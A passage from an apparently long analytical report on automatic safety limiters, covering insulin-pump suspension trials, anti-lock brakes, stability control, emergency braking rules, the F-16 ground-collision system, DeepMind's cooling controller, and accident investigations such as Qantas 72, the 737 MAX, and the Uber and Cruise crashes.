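Stopping insulin for too long raises glucose, and high glucose damages the body over time. Four hours after a night-time low began, the average reading was 162 with the limiter and 140 without it. When the pump had stopped for the full two hours at night, 26 percent of readings taken two hours after it restarted were above 200.

These rises had little effect on average glucose over the three months. The researchers measured it with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects glucose over the preceding weeks. The difference between the groups was 0.05 percentage points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.15, well below the limit of 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that too little insulin can cause.

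Participants knew which pump they had, and its manufacturer, Medtronic, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The trial counted low-glucose episodes with the same kind of sensor that triggered the limiter, so any episode the sensor missed went uncounted in both groups. An independent laboratory test such as glycated haemoglobin avoids that problem, but it can show only whether the limiter raised average glucose, not whether it prevented low-glucose episodes.

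#### Stopping before the low

Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian diabetes specialists, therefore advises against relying on suspension to treat low blood glucose that has already begun. In the ASPIRE trial, a third of the two-hour night-time suspensions ended with glucose still below 70 mg/dL.

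Newer pumps predict glucose levels half an hour ahead and stop insulin early. Basal-IQ, described in *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, suspends insulin if it expects a reading of 80 or less within 30 minutes, or if the current reading is 70 or less. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that predictive suspension reduced lows in a six-week randomised trial of 103 people aged 6 to 72.

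How much a predictive limiter helps also depends on what causes the low glucose. *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* compared the lowest glucose people reached with the limiter on and off. After an extra dose of insulin, the average was about 67 with the limiter and 60 without it. When the overnight insulin rate was too high, it was about 70 with the limiter and 49 without it, though only six people took part in that test. The limiter can withhold insulin but can't replace glucose that the muscles have already used during exercise. After exercise, the averages were 63 with the limiter and 61 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

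The operator can also turn a good override into an overcorrection. Someone who notices low glucose will usually eat sugar, and if the pump has also stopped insulin, the two together push glucose too high. The Italian specialists call this "double treatment" and advise people who have eaten sugar to restart their insulin as soon as their glucose is back to normal.

The wider evidence agrees with ASPIRE, but it isn't independent of the industry. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, 10 of them randomised, with 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the studies and supplied equipment or other support for three more. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, another review, also concludes that the Medtronic threshold feature reduces lows but causes slightly more high glucose.

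### Skill, signal and false alarms

| | Anti-lock brakes | Racing limiters | Insulin suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One professional test driver | Volunteers, mostly new to racing | Experienced patients, often asleep |
| Safety signal | Wheel speed, accurate but misleading on gravel | Learned estimate of the future margin | Glucose reading with an average error of 13.6% |
| Cost of a needless override | A moment of weaker braking | Lost time and an unwanted tug on the controls | Some hours of raised glucose |

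Only the braking tests compared a limiter with an expert who was alert and trying hard. The limiter did better on most paved surfaces because it could control individual wheels, which no driver can do, however skilled. The racing study provides no comparable evidence, since a professional driver might leave the track so rarely that the limiter would mostly be a hindrance.

With insulin pumps, the operator's skill matters less than whether they can sense low blood sugar. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of treatment in children and adolescents, reports that automatically suspending insulin reduces moderate and severe lows, particularly in people who have trouble sensing them. Healio's *‘Suspend-before-low’ feature reduces hypoglycemia with pump therapy in type 1 diabetes* (2019) describes a trial in adults with this problem, who had fewer lows when the pump suspended insulin before a predicted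 low.

The pump's signal is the least accurate of the three. With the sensor's average error, a true glucose of 80 could produce a reading of 69 and stop the insulin unnecessarily. The limiter is still useful because a short interruption does little harm, so frequent false alarms are tolerable. In ASPIRE it stopped the pump about twice a day per person, and more than half of the interruptions lasted less than five minutes, presumably because the wearer restarted the insulin. A car that braked hard twice a day for no reason would be unbearable and dangerous.

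How much abruptness matters varies in the same way. Stopping a pump completely is as abrupt as an override can be, but it affects the body gradually, and a sleeping person may not notice. Abrupt overrides bothered the racing drivers because they could feel the machine counteracting their steering.

### What a short trial with volunteers misses

The NHTSA driver knew which surface was coming and when to brake. An ordinary driver surprised by a child in the road may press too gently to activate the anti-lock system, or let go when the pedal starts to pulse. Because the tests used only one driver, they compared ways of using the pedal, not people of different ability. The racing volunteers faced no real danger, since a crash only put them back on the track at a standstill. People may take risks in a game that they wouldn't take on a road.

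In the last racing session, when everybody drove unaided, both groups that had used a limiter became slower, while the group without one kept improving. The differences were not significant, but Oh and colleagues consider them a possible sign of over-reliance. Drivers had used the limiter for only ten minutes, which is too short to measure over-reliance.

Severe harm is usually too rare for a short trial to measure. In the ASPIRE control group, severe lows occurred 0.13 times per person per year. A trial would need about 360 person-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a limiter halved this rate, and ASPIRE had about 30 per group. Its organisers also excluded the people with the most to gain, those who had had more than one severe low in the previous six months.

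Trial volunteers use the equipment as the protocol requires. The ASPIRE participants were told to keep the limiter on every night, and they had to wear their sensors at least 80 percent of the time to qualify for the trial. Outside a trial, a patient who is tired of the alarms can switch the feature off. Even a limiter that nobody switches off may help less on the road than on a track. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans (1998) considers the track advantage of anti-lock brakes convincing but their effect on crash risk much less clear.

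## Records of limiters in everyday use

On a test track, anti-lock brakes outperformed an expert driver on most paved surfaces. But Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, used crash records for 1995 to 2007 and found that cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in almost as many fatal crashes on American roads as cars without them. They couldn't fully explain this result.

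### Anti-lock brakes on the road

Researchers compare cars of the same makes and models with and without anti-lock brakes. To allow for possible differences in the number of cars and the distance driven, they count both crashes that the brakes could plausibly affect, such as running off the road or hitting a pedestrian, and crashes that the brakes could hardly affect, such as being hit while standing still. If the brakes make no difference, the ratio of the first kind to the second should be the same in both sets of cars.

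An early NHTSA evaluation compared cars from the last two model years without anti-lock brakes with cars from the first two model years with them. The earlier cars had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 fatal multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. The later cars had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. Fatal run-off-road crashes therefore rose by 28 percent relative to the multi-vehicle crashes.

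The ratio doesn't remove every difference. If a manufacturer added anti-lock brakes and a more powerful engine in the same year, the method would attribute any crashes caused by the engine to the brakes. Many models gained frontal airbags at about the same time as anti-lock brakes. Airbags turn some fatal crashes into survivable ones, so earlier studies that ignored them overestimated the brakes' benefit. Kahane and Dang corrected for airbags and had far more data than those studies.

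Their estimates for passenger cars were as follows.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 1% more | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Running off the road | 9% more | 34% more | 1% more | 13% more |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | No change | 8% more | 8% more |
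| Hitting another vehicle, driver at fault | 4% fewer | 12% fewer | 17% fewer | 37% fewer |

The overall effect on fatal crashes could easily be chance, but it combines a rise in running off the road with a fall in collisions with pedestrians, and those two changes probably aren't chance. The brakes clearly reduced crashes in general. They most reduced collisions between vehicles on slippery roads, and these are usually less deadly than hitting a tree.

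One early explanation was that drivers didn't know how to use the brakes. Some pumped the pedal as they would in an older car, or let go when it began to vibrate. From 1995, the government and manufacturers taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was smaller in later data but didn't disappear.

In another study, Harless and Hoffer found the early increase almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes were in 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11 percent fewer. Three years later the difference had disappeared.

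The brakes may also have made panicked steering more dangerous, because a car that can still steer while braking hard can swerve off the road. The largest increases fit this explanation. Fatal sideways impacts with fixed objects, which usually follow a loss of control, rose by 30 percent on all roads and by 85 percent on wet or icy ones. But Kahane and Dang found no convincing evidence for any of the proposed causes.

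### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) uses much of the same hardware as anti-lock brakes, but it compares the course the driver is steering with the way the car is actually moving. If the car slides wide of a bend, ESC can brake the inside rear wheel to turn the nose inwards. If the tail swings out, it can brake the outside front wheel to straighten the car. It can also reduce engine power. Unlike anti-lock brakes, which act only when the driver brakes, ESC can act before the driver has noticed the skid.

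NHTSA's 2007 evaluation compared vehicles that had both stability control and anti-lock brakes with earlier vehicles of the same makes and models that had only anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang report that fatal run-off-road crashes were 36 percent lower in cars with stability control and 70 percent lower in light trucks, which include vans and sport utility vehicles. Fatal crashes of all types were 14 percent lower in cars and 28 percent lower in light trucks, though only the reduction for light trucks was statistically significant.

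Anti-lock brakes increase fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 9 percent, and stability control then reduces the new total by 36 percent. Together, the two systems reduce these crashes by 30 percent compared with having neither (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70).

The early estimates came mainly from expensive models, whose owners may not drive like everyone else. Comparing the same model before and after it gained stability control helps with this, but can't show that the benefit would be as large in a cheap car. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) used more data. Its estimates of effectiveness, as summarized by U.S. DOT (2014), were 37.8 percent for cars and 55.9 percent for light trucks. The benefit in light trucks was smaller than first estimated, but still very large. A separate NHTSA evaluation, which allowed for body type and travel speed, also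 found fewer crashes that began with a rollover.

*Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that stability control saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and just over 7,000 over the five years. Nobody can count these people individually, so the figures are calculated from an estimate of the system's effectiveness and are only as good as that estimate. If stability control prevents 37.8 percent of a certain kind of death, then 100 such deaths in cars that have it are the remaining 62.2 percent of about 161, which means it prevented about 61.

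The United States never required anti-lock brakes on light vehicles through a separate rule. NHTSA set the idea aside in 1996 because the crash records didn't support it. But it required stability control on all new light vehicles from September 2011, and because stability control needs to release and reapply the brakes at each wheel, those vehicles had to have anti-lock brakes too.

### Do drivers use up the safety margin?

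*Risk compensation* means taking more risks because a safety device makes them seem less dangerous. A driver who believes anti-lock brakes shorten every stop by ten metres might follow the car ahead ten metres more closely. According to risk homeostasis theory, the strong form of the idea, people adjust their behaviour until the risk returns to the level they are willing to accept.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested the theory of risk homeostasis on anti-lock brakes in German traffic. The theory predicts that the brakes won't reduce accidents in the long run, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. The best-known evidence comes from taxis in Munich, about half of which had the brakes. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*, taxis with and without the brakes had substantially the same crash rate. Observers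 who rode as ordinary passengers noted sharper turns and poorer lane-keeping in the taxis with anti-lock brakes.

Taxis doing the same work in the same city make a fairer comparison than private cars, whose owners chose what to buy. The observations also suggest a cause, which crash counts alone can't. The same article cites studies from Canada, Denmark and Germany in which drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later.

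But equal crash rates don't prove that drivers cancelled out a benefit. City taxis may have few of the crashes that the brakes can prevent, in which case the rates would be similar even if nobody changed how they drove.

The American records are also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the theory. If anti-lock brakes led drivers to follow too closely, they should hit the car in front more often. Instead, drivers with the brakes were at fault in 17 percent fewer collisions with other vehicles, and crashes overall fell by 6 percent. Kahane and Dang report that an NHTSA research programme, which included a driving simulator and a long-term study of ordinary drivers, found little evidence that people drove more aggressively with the brakes. Compensation could still explain part of the result if drivers took their extra risks in bends, where a mistake sends the car off the road.

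Stability control also fits poorly with the idea that drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks. It makes a car easier to hold on a slippery bend, so drivers could have used it to corner faster, yet fatal run-off-road crashes fell sharply. Perhaps people adapt less to a device they rarely feel working. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, began by noting that little was known about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt to it.

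### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data under an independent operator (NHTSA, *PARTS*). The partnership matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025).

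Emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. The partnership's first study found reductions of 49 percent in these crashes and 53 percent in those with injuries. That study compared vehicles with both emergency braking and a collision warning to vehicles with neither, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* (2022). Some drivers will have responded to the warning, so the braking does not account for the whole reduction.

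The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, estimated a similar reduction of about half from its own comparisons. For systems that detect pedestrians, it found about 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the institute's president, David Harkey, cited the poor performance in the dark when he welcomed a stricter federal rule.

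Differences in the cars' owners, tyres or headlights are unlikely to explain a fall of half, but they might explain the gap between 46 and 52 percent.

#### Braking for nothing

Police reports describe crashes, so they contain almost no information about needless stops. They can also attribute the harm to the wrong car. If a car brakes for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, the second car counts as the striking car, so a study of how often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead would leave that crash out.

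Complaints fill part of the gap. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes coming to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Other truck drivers have described false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend. The complaints show that some false alarms are dangerous, but we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them because nobody knows how many drivers had the same experience and didn't complain, or how far the trucks had travelled.

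Developers can also disable a limiter because they fear it will brake unnecessarily. Uber did so for this reason with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

#### The American rule

Nearly all new American cars have automatic emergency braking because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last part of that promise, which covered heavier pickups and vans. The standard was low, since a system could pass by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, although many current systems do much better.

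A federal rule from 2024, known as FMVSS 127, asks for far more. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour).
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 miles per hour, and with a pedestrian at up to 45.
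- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

Higher speeds are difficult because the limiter must start braking earlier to avoid a crash completely. To stop just short of a stationary car, a vehicle that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared must start braking when the time to impact is *v*/(2 × 8) seconds, where *v* is its speed in metres per second. At 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second), that is 0.7 seconds, at a distance of about 8 metres. At 62 miles per hour (27.7 metres per second), it is 1.7 seconds and 48 metres. An attentive driver would nearly always have acted before only 0.7 seconds remained, but may still be about to change lanes with 1.7 seconds left. At the higher speed, the limiter therefore has to recognise the obstacle from six times as far away and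 brake in more situations where the driver was about to deal with it.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a compliance deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers and 2030 for small ones. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving both dates back by two years. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal.

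Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that John Bozzella, the head of the trade association, argues that without substantial changes the rule would make equipped cars drive unpredictably and erratically. Carmakers would also bear much of the cost, which the agency had estimated at 354 million dollars a year. The agency had put the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at 5.82 to 7.26 billion dollars. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the government is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

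The crash records show that today's systems prevent many crashes. But the records can't settle this dispute, because the rule would make cars brake earlier and at higher speeds, where both the benefit and the false-alarm rate could be quite different.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in 2014. The aircraft carries a digital map of the height of the terrain, and its navigation system supplies its position. The limiter repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

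1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, starting now.
2. It looks up the terrain around that path and adds a safety margin to its height.
3. If the predicted path clears the terrain, the limiter does nothing.
4. If the path is about to touch it, the limiter takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

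Like model predictive shielding, the limiter checks the path the fallback would take. Even if the pilot is flying toward a mountain, the limiter does not intervene as long as a recovery remains possible.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second, partly rolled over. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses 141 metres of height. In the 5 g pull-up that follows, gravity offsets roughly 1 g, which leaves about 39 metres per second squared to bend the path upwards. The path is close to a circle of radius 200²/39, or about 1,020 metres, so the aircraft loses another 300 metres before it levels out. The recovery must therefore begin about 440 metres above the ground, plus the safety margin.

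A system that only warned the pilot would have to allow for reaction time. Two extra seconds at this speed and angle use up 283 metres, so the warning would have to come at about 720 metres. A pilot practising a low attack might plan to pull out at 600 metres and would get a warning on every correct run. Because the limiter acts on its own, it can wait until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up. This is how its designers met the requirement not to interfere, which they ranked above preventing collisions.

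Because the limiter waits before acting, any mistake in the map, the position or the predicted turn reduces the remaining height, and there is no time for a second attempt. Waiting is still workable because mountains don't move and engineers know the aircraft's behaviour well, whereas a car's emergency brakes have to deal with pedestrians, whose next step nobody can know in advance.

The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Investigators can reconstruct each case from flight data. When the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was seconds from the ground, as in the student pilot's case in 2016, there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. The evidence is weaker when the pilot was awake and might have recovered unaided. This total also leaves out flights on which the system worked badly, so it can't show how often the limiter raised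 a false alarm.

The limiter is designed to prevent only one kind of accident, flying into the ground. It can't prevent a mid-air collision or keep an aircraft flying after the engine fails. It doesn't act during landing, when the pilot means to approach the ground. Its terrain map also omits most towers and cables. The oldest F-16s at first flew without the limiter because their analogue flight computers couldn't run it. Deaths in any of these cases would appear in the accident statistics as ones the limiter failed to prevent, even though it had not malfunctioned.

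### A learned controller in service

Google has let neural networks run the cooling of some of its data centres, where a bad command could overheat the servers. The first system, introduced in 2016, only made recommendations, which staff carried out. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported at the time that the system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that a newer version was controlling the equipment directly.

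Every five minutes, the 2018 system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the system chose the most efficient combination that met a list of safety constraints. Its commands then passed through several further checks:

- The system discarded actions when the networks' confidence in their predictions was low.
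- The data centre's own control system compared each command with a separate set of limits before carrying it out.
- If communication failed or a command broke a limit, ordinary rule-based control took over.
- Staff could switch to ordinary control whenever they chose.

The second check matters most for independence because the networks ran in the cloud, while the local control system was on site and would have enforced its limits even if the cloud software had failed completely. This is a switching limiter with an unusually good fallback, since ordinary control had already run the building for years. Cooling also changes slowly, so there is time to hand over control without an abrupt change.

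DeepMind reported that average energy savings grew from 12 percent when the system started to about 30 percent over nine months, as the system gathered more data. It compared the equipment with its own earlier performance, so changes in weather or server workload could account for part of the difference. DeepMind was measuring its own product, and it did not report how often the limits or the fallback had been needed.

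Its engineers said they had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of operation than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability. They didn't say how much smaller the savings were. The difference between the 40 percent reported in 2016 and the 30 percent reported in 2018 doesn't show this, because the first figure was a maximum and the second an average.

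A modest limit on a fan's speed can waste a lot of power. The power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so it uses about 12.5 percent of full power at half speed and 21.6 percent at 60 percent speed. If a designer sets the minimum speed at 60 percent when 50 would have been enough, the fan uses over 70 percent more power whenever the controller would have chosen 50.

Later projects have reported smaller savings. In 2022, DeepMind and the cooling manufacturer Trane reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning used about 9 and 13 percent less energy than the existing one in live experiments at two commercial buildings. In 2024, Meta reported that a controller it had trained in a simulator cut supply-fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in a group of its data centres. Neither project's results are comparable with Google's, since fans are only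 one part of a cooling system and some buildings waste more energy to begin with.

### Features that go with success

| Limiter | What triggers it | Who completes the manoeuvre | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | A wheel about to lock | The driver | Fewer crashes, no clear change in fatal ones |
| Stability control | The car leaving the course the driver is steering | Limiter and driver together | Large fall in fatal run-off-road crashes |
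| Emergency braking | An obstacle ahead | The limiter | About half as many front-to-rear crashes |
| Auto GCAS | A recovery path about to touch the ground | The limiter | More than ten pilots saved |
| Cooling limits | A setting outside the permitted range | Ordinary control | Energy savings of about 30 percent, safety record unpublished |

Anti-lock brakes only keep the wheels from locking, so a driver who may be frightened or drunk still has to handle the rest of the emergency. Stability control measures something closer to the crash and doesn't need the driver to act correctly first. The same is true of emergency braking and Auto GCAS, which complete the manoeuvre themselves.

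The more successful limiters also do nothing almost all of the time. In the break-even rule, this keeps the total harm from false alarms low even if the limiter is simple. Auto GCAS rarely acts because it waits before intervening, and the early emergency brakes rarely acted because they mainly handled low speeds. The cooling limits, by contrast, restrict the controller all the time. Google could accept this because the restriction used some extra electricity but didn't frighten a driver or spoil a training flight.

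Five cases are too few to separate these features, and each record measures success differently. The selection of limiters with records is also biased, because manufacturers tend to withdraw or redesign devices that drivers can't stand, and drivers switch them off if they can. A limiter with ten years of data is therefore usually one that people tolerated.

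## Accident investigations

Crash records show how a limiter performs on average. Accident investigators reconstruct single failures from recorded data, sometimes to a hundredth of a second.

### Flight envelope protection

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On an airliner with electronic controls, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. *Flight envelope protection* is a limiter in those computers. In an Airbus, it normally limits the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick.

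Another limit is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond that, the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, and if it gets too close to the critical value, the computers lower the nose even if the pilot is pulling back.

#### Qantas Flight 72

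On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Three units supplied its flight computers with air data, including the angle of attack. One unit began sending occasional false values marked as valid, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the aircraft down.

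To guard against false readings, the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three units for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The limiter responded to the resulting false angle as if the aircraft were stalling. For example, if the true angle was 2 degrees and the faulty unit reported 50, the average would be 26 degrees, far above the angle at which an airliner stalls.

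The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, the aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The pilots could do little to prevent this. They faced a stream of mostly false warnings and had no procedure for this fault. The unit kept malfunctioning until somebody shut it down, but the crew could not tell from the warnings that it was about to cause a dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate. Airbus later issued a procedure and redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

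Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had not found the flaw. Ordinary flight testing would have had almost no chance of finding it, since this accident was the only time in over 28 million flight hours that it affected an aircraft's path. Certification rules allowed a hazard this rare if it was unlikely to destroy the aircraft.

A third sensor helps only if the other two don't fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the correct one. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet while the pilots pulled back on the controls. They later regained normal control by switching off an air-data unit, which made the computers drop the angle-of-attack protection. Calculating the angle from speed, weight and lift might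 have protected against this common-cause failure, because ice on the vanes would not have affected the calculation.

The ATSB did not establish what triggered the fault in the Qantas unit, but could not rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip. In November 2025, Airbus required urgent changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after a JetBlue flight suddenly lost height. The company said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspected weakness was in a flight-control computer, so better sensors would not have removed it.

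#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines added lift that made the nose too easy to raise. Boeing added an automatic trim function called MCAS to restore the expected feel of the controls. When the measured angle of attack was too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

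MCAS issued its own stabiliser commands and did not check the pilot's. It therefore differed from the envelope limiters on Airbus aircraft, which restrict what the pilot's command can do near a boundary. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt and reverse this with a trim switch, but if the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

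MCAS limited the size of each stabiliser movement but not the total. If pilots reversed only 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree movement, five cycles would leave the stabiliser a further 2.5 degrees out of position. It also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS, an automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who applied less nose-up trim. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

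The pilots could disconnect electric trim with two switches between the seats. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, used the switches and reached their destination. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had to work out the right response from its symptoms while also dealing with false stall and speed warnings. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the stabiliser. Electric trim came back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

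Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. This last change limits the harm a wrong signal can cause, even if both sensors fail together. A similar limit also explains why Qantas 72 was survivable. The false command was violent but short, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the same flaw could have had a worse outcome.

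### A brake held back in Tempe

A designer worried about false signals can require the limiter to wait for confirmation before it acts. Uber did this with the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The following times come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

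| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 45 to 44 | The label changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
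| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training for its vehicle operators covered this hazard.

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, it applied the maximum permitted braking only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking could still have made the impact less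 severe.

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Uber allowed deceleration to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, braking at once under that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, while the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later would have reduced it to below 25 miles per hour. Removing the delay alone would have helped much less than also letting the brakes act faster.

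The car had a second limiter, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. They did not cite false alarms as a reason. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. In a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

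Uber was relying on the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for expecting continuous attention from someone with almost nothing to do. People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with one person about five months earlier, and its managers seldom checked the in-car video. The software gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the driver, who was meant to act during that second, had to notice the emergency unaided.

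After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's system switched on. It changed the frequency of its own radars, which solved the interference, and put a second person back in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash. The result may not hold at higher speeds, where a limiter has to brake earlier.

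### A fallback that caused the harm

The limiter in the Tempe car should have responded more strongly. Five years later in San Francisco, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did further harm because its fallback made it move when the car should have stayed still.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

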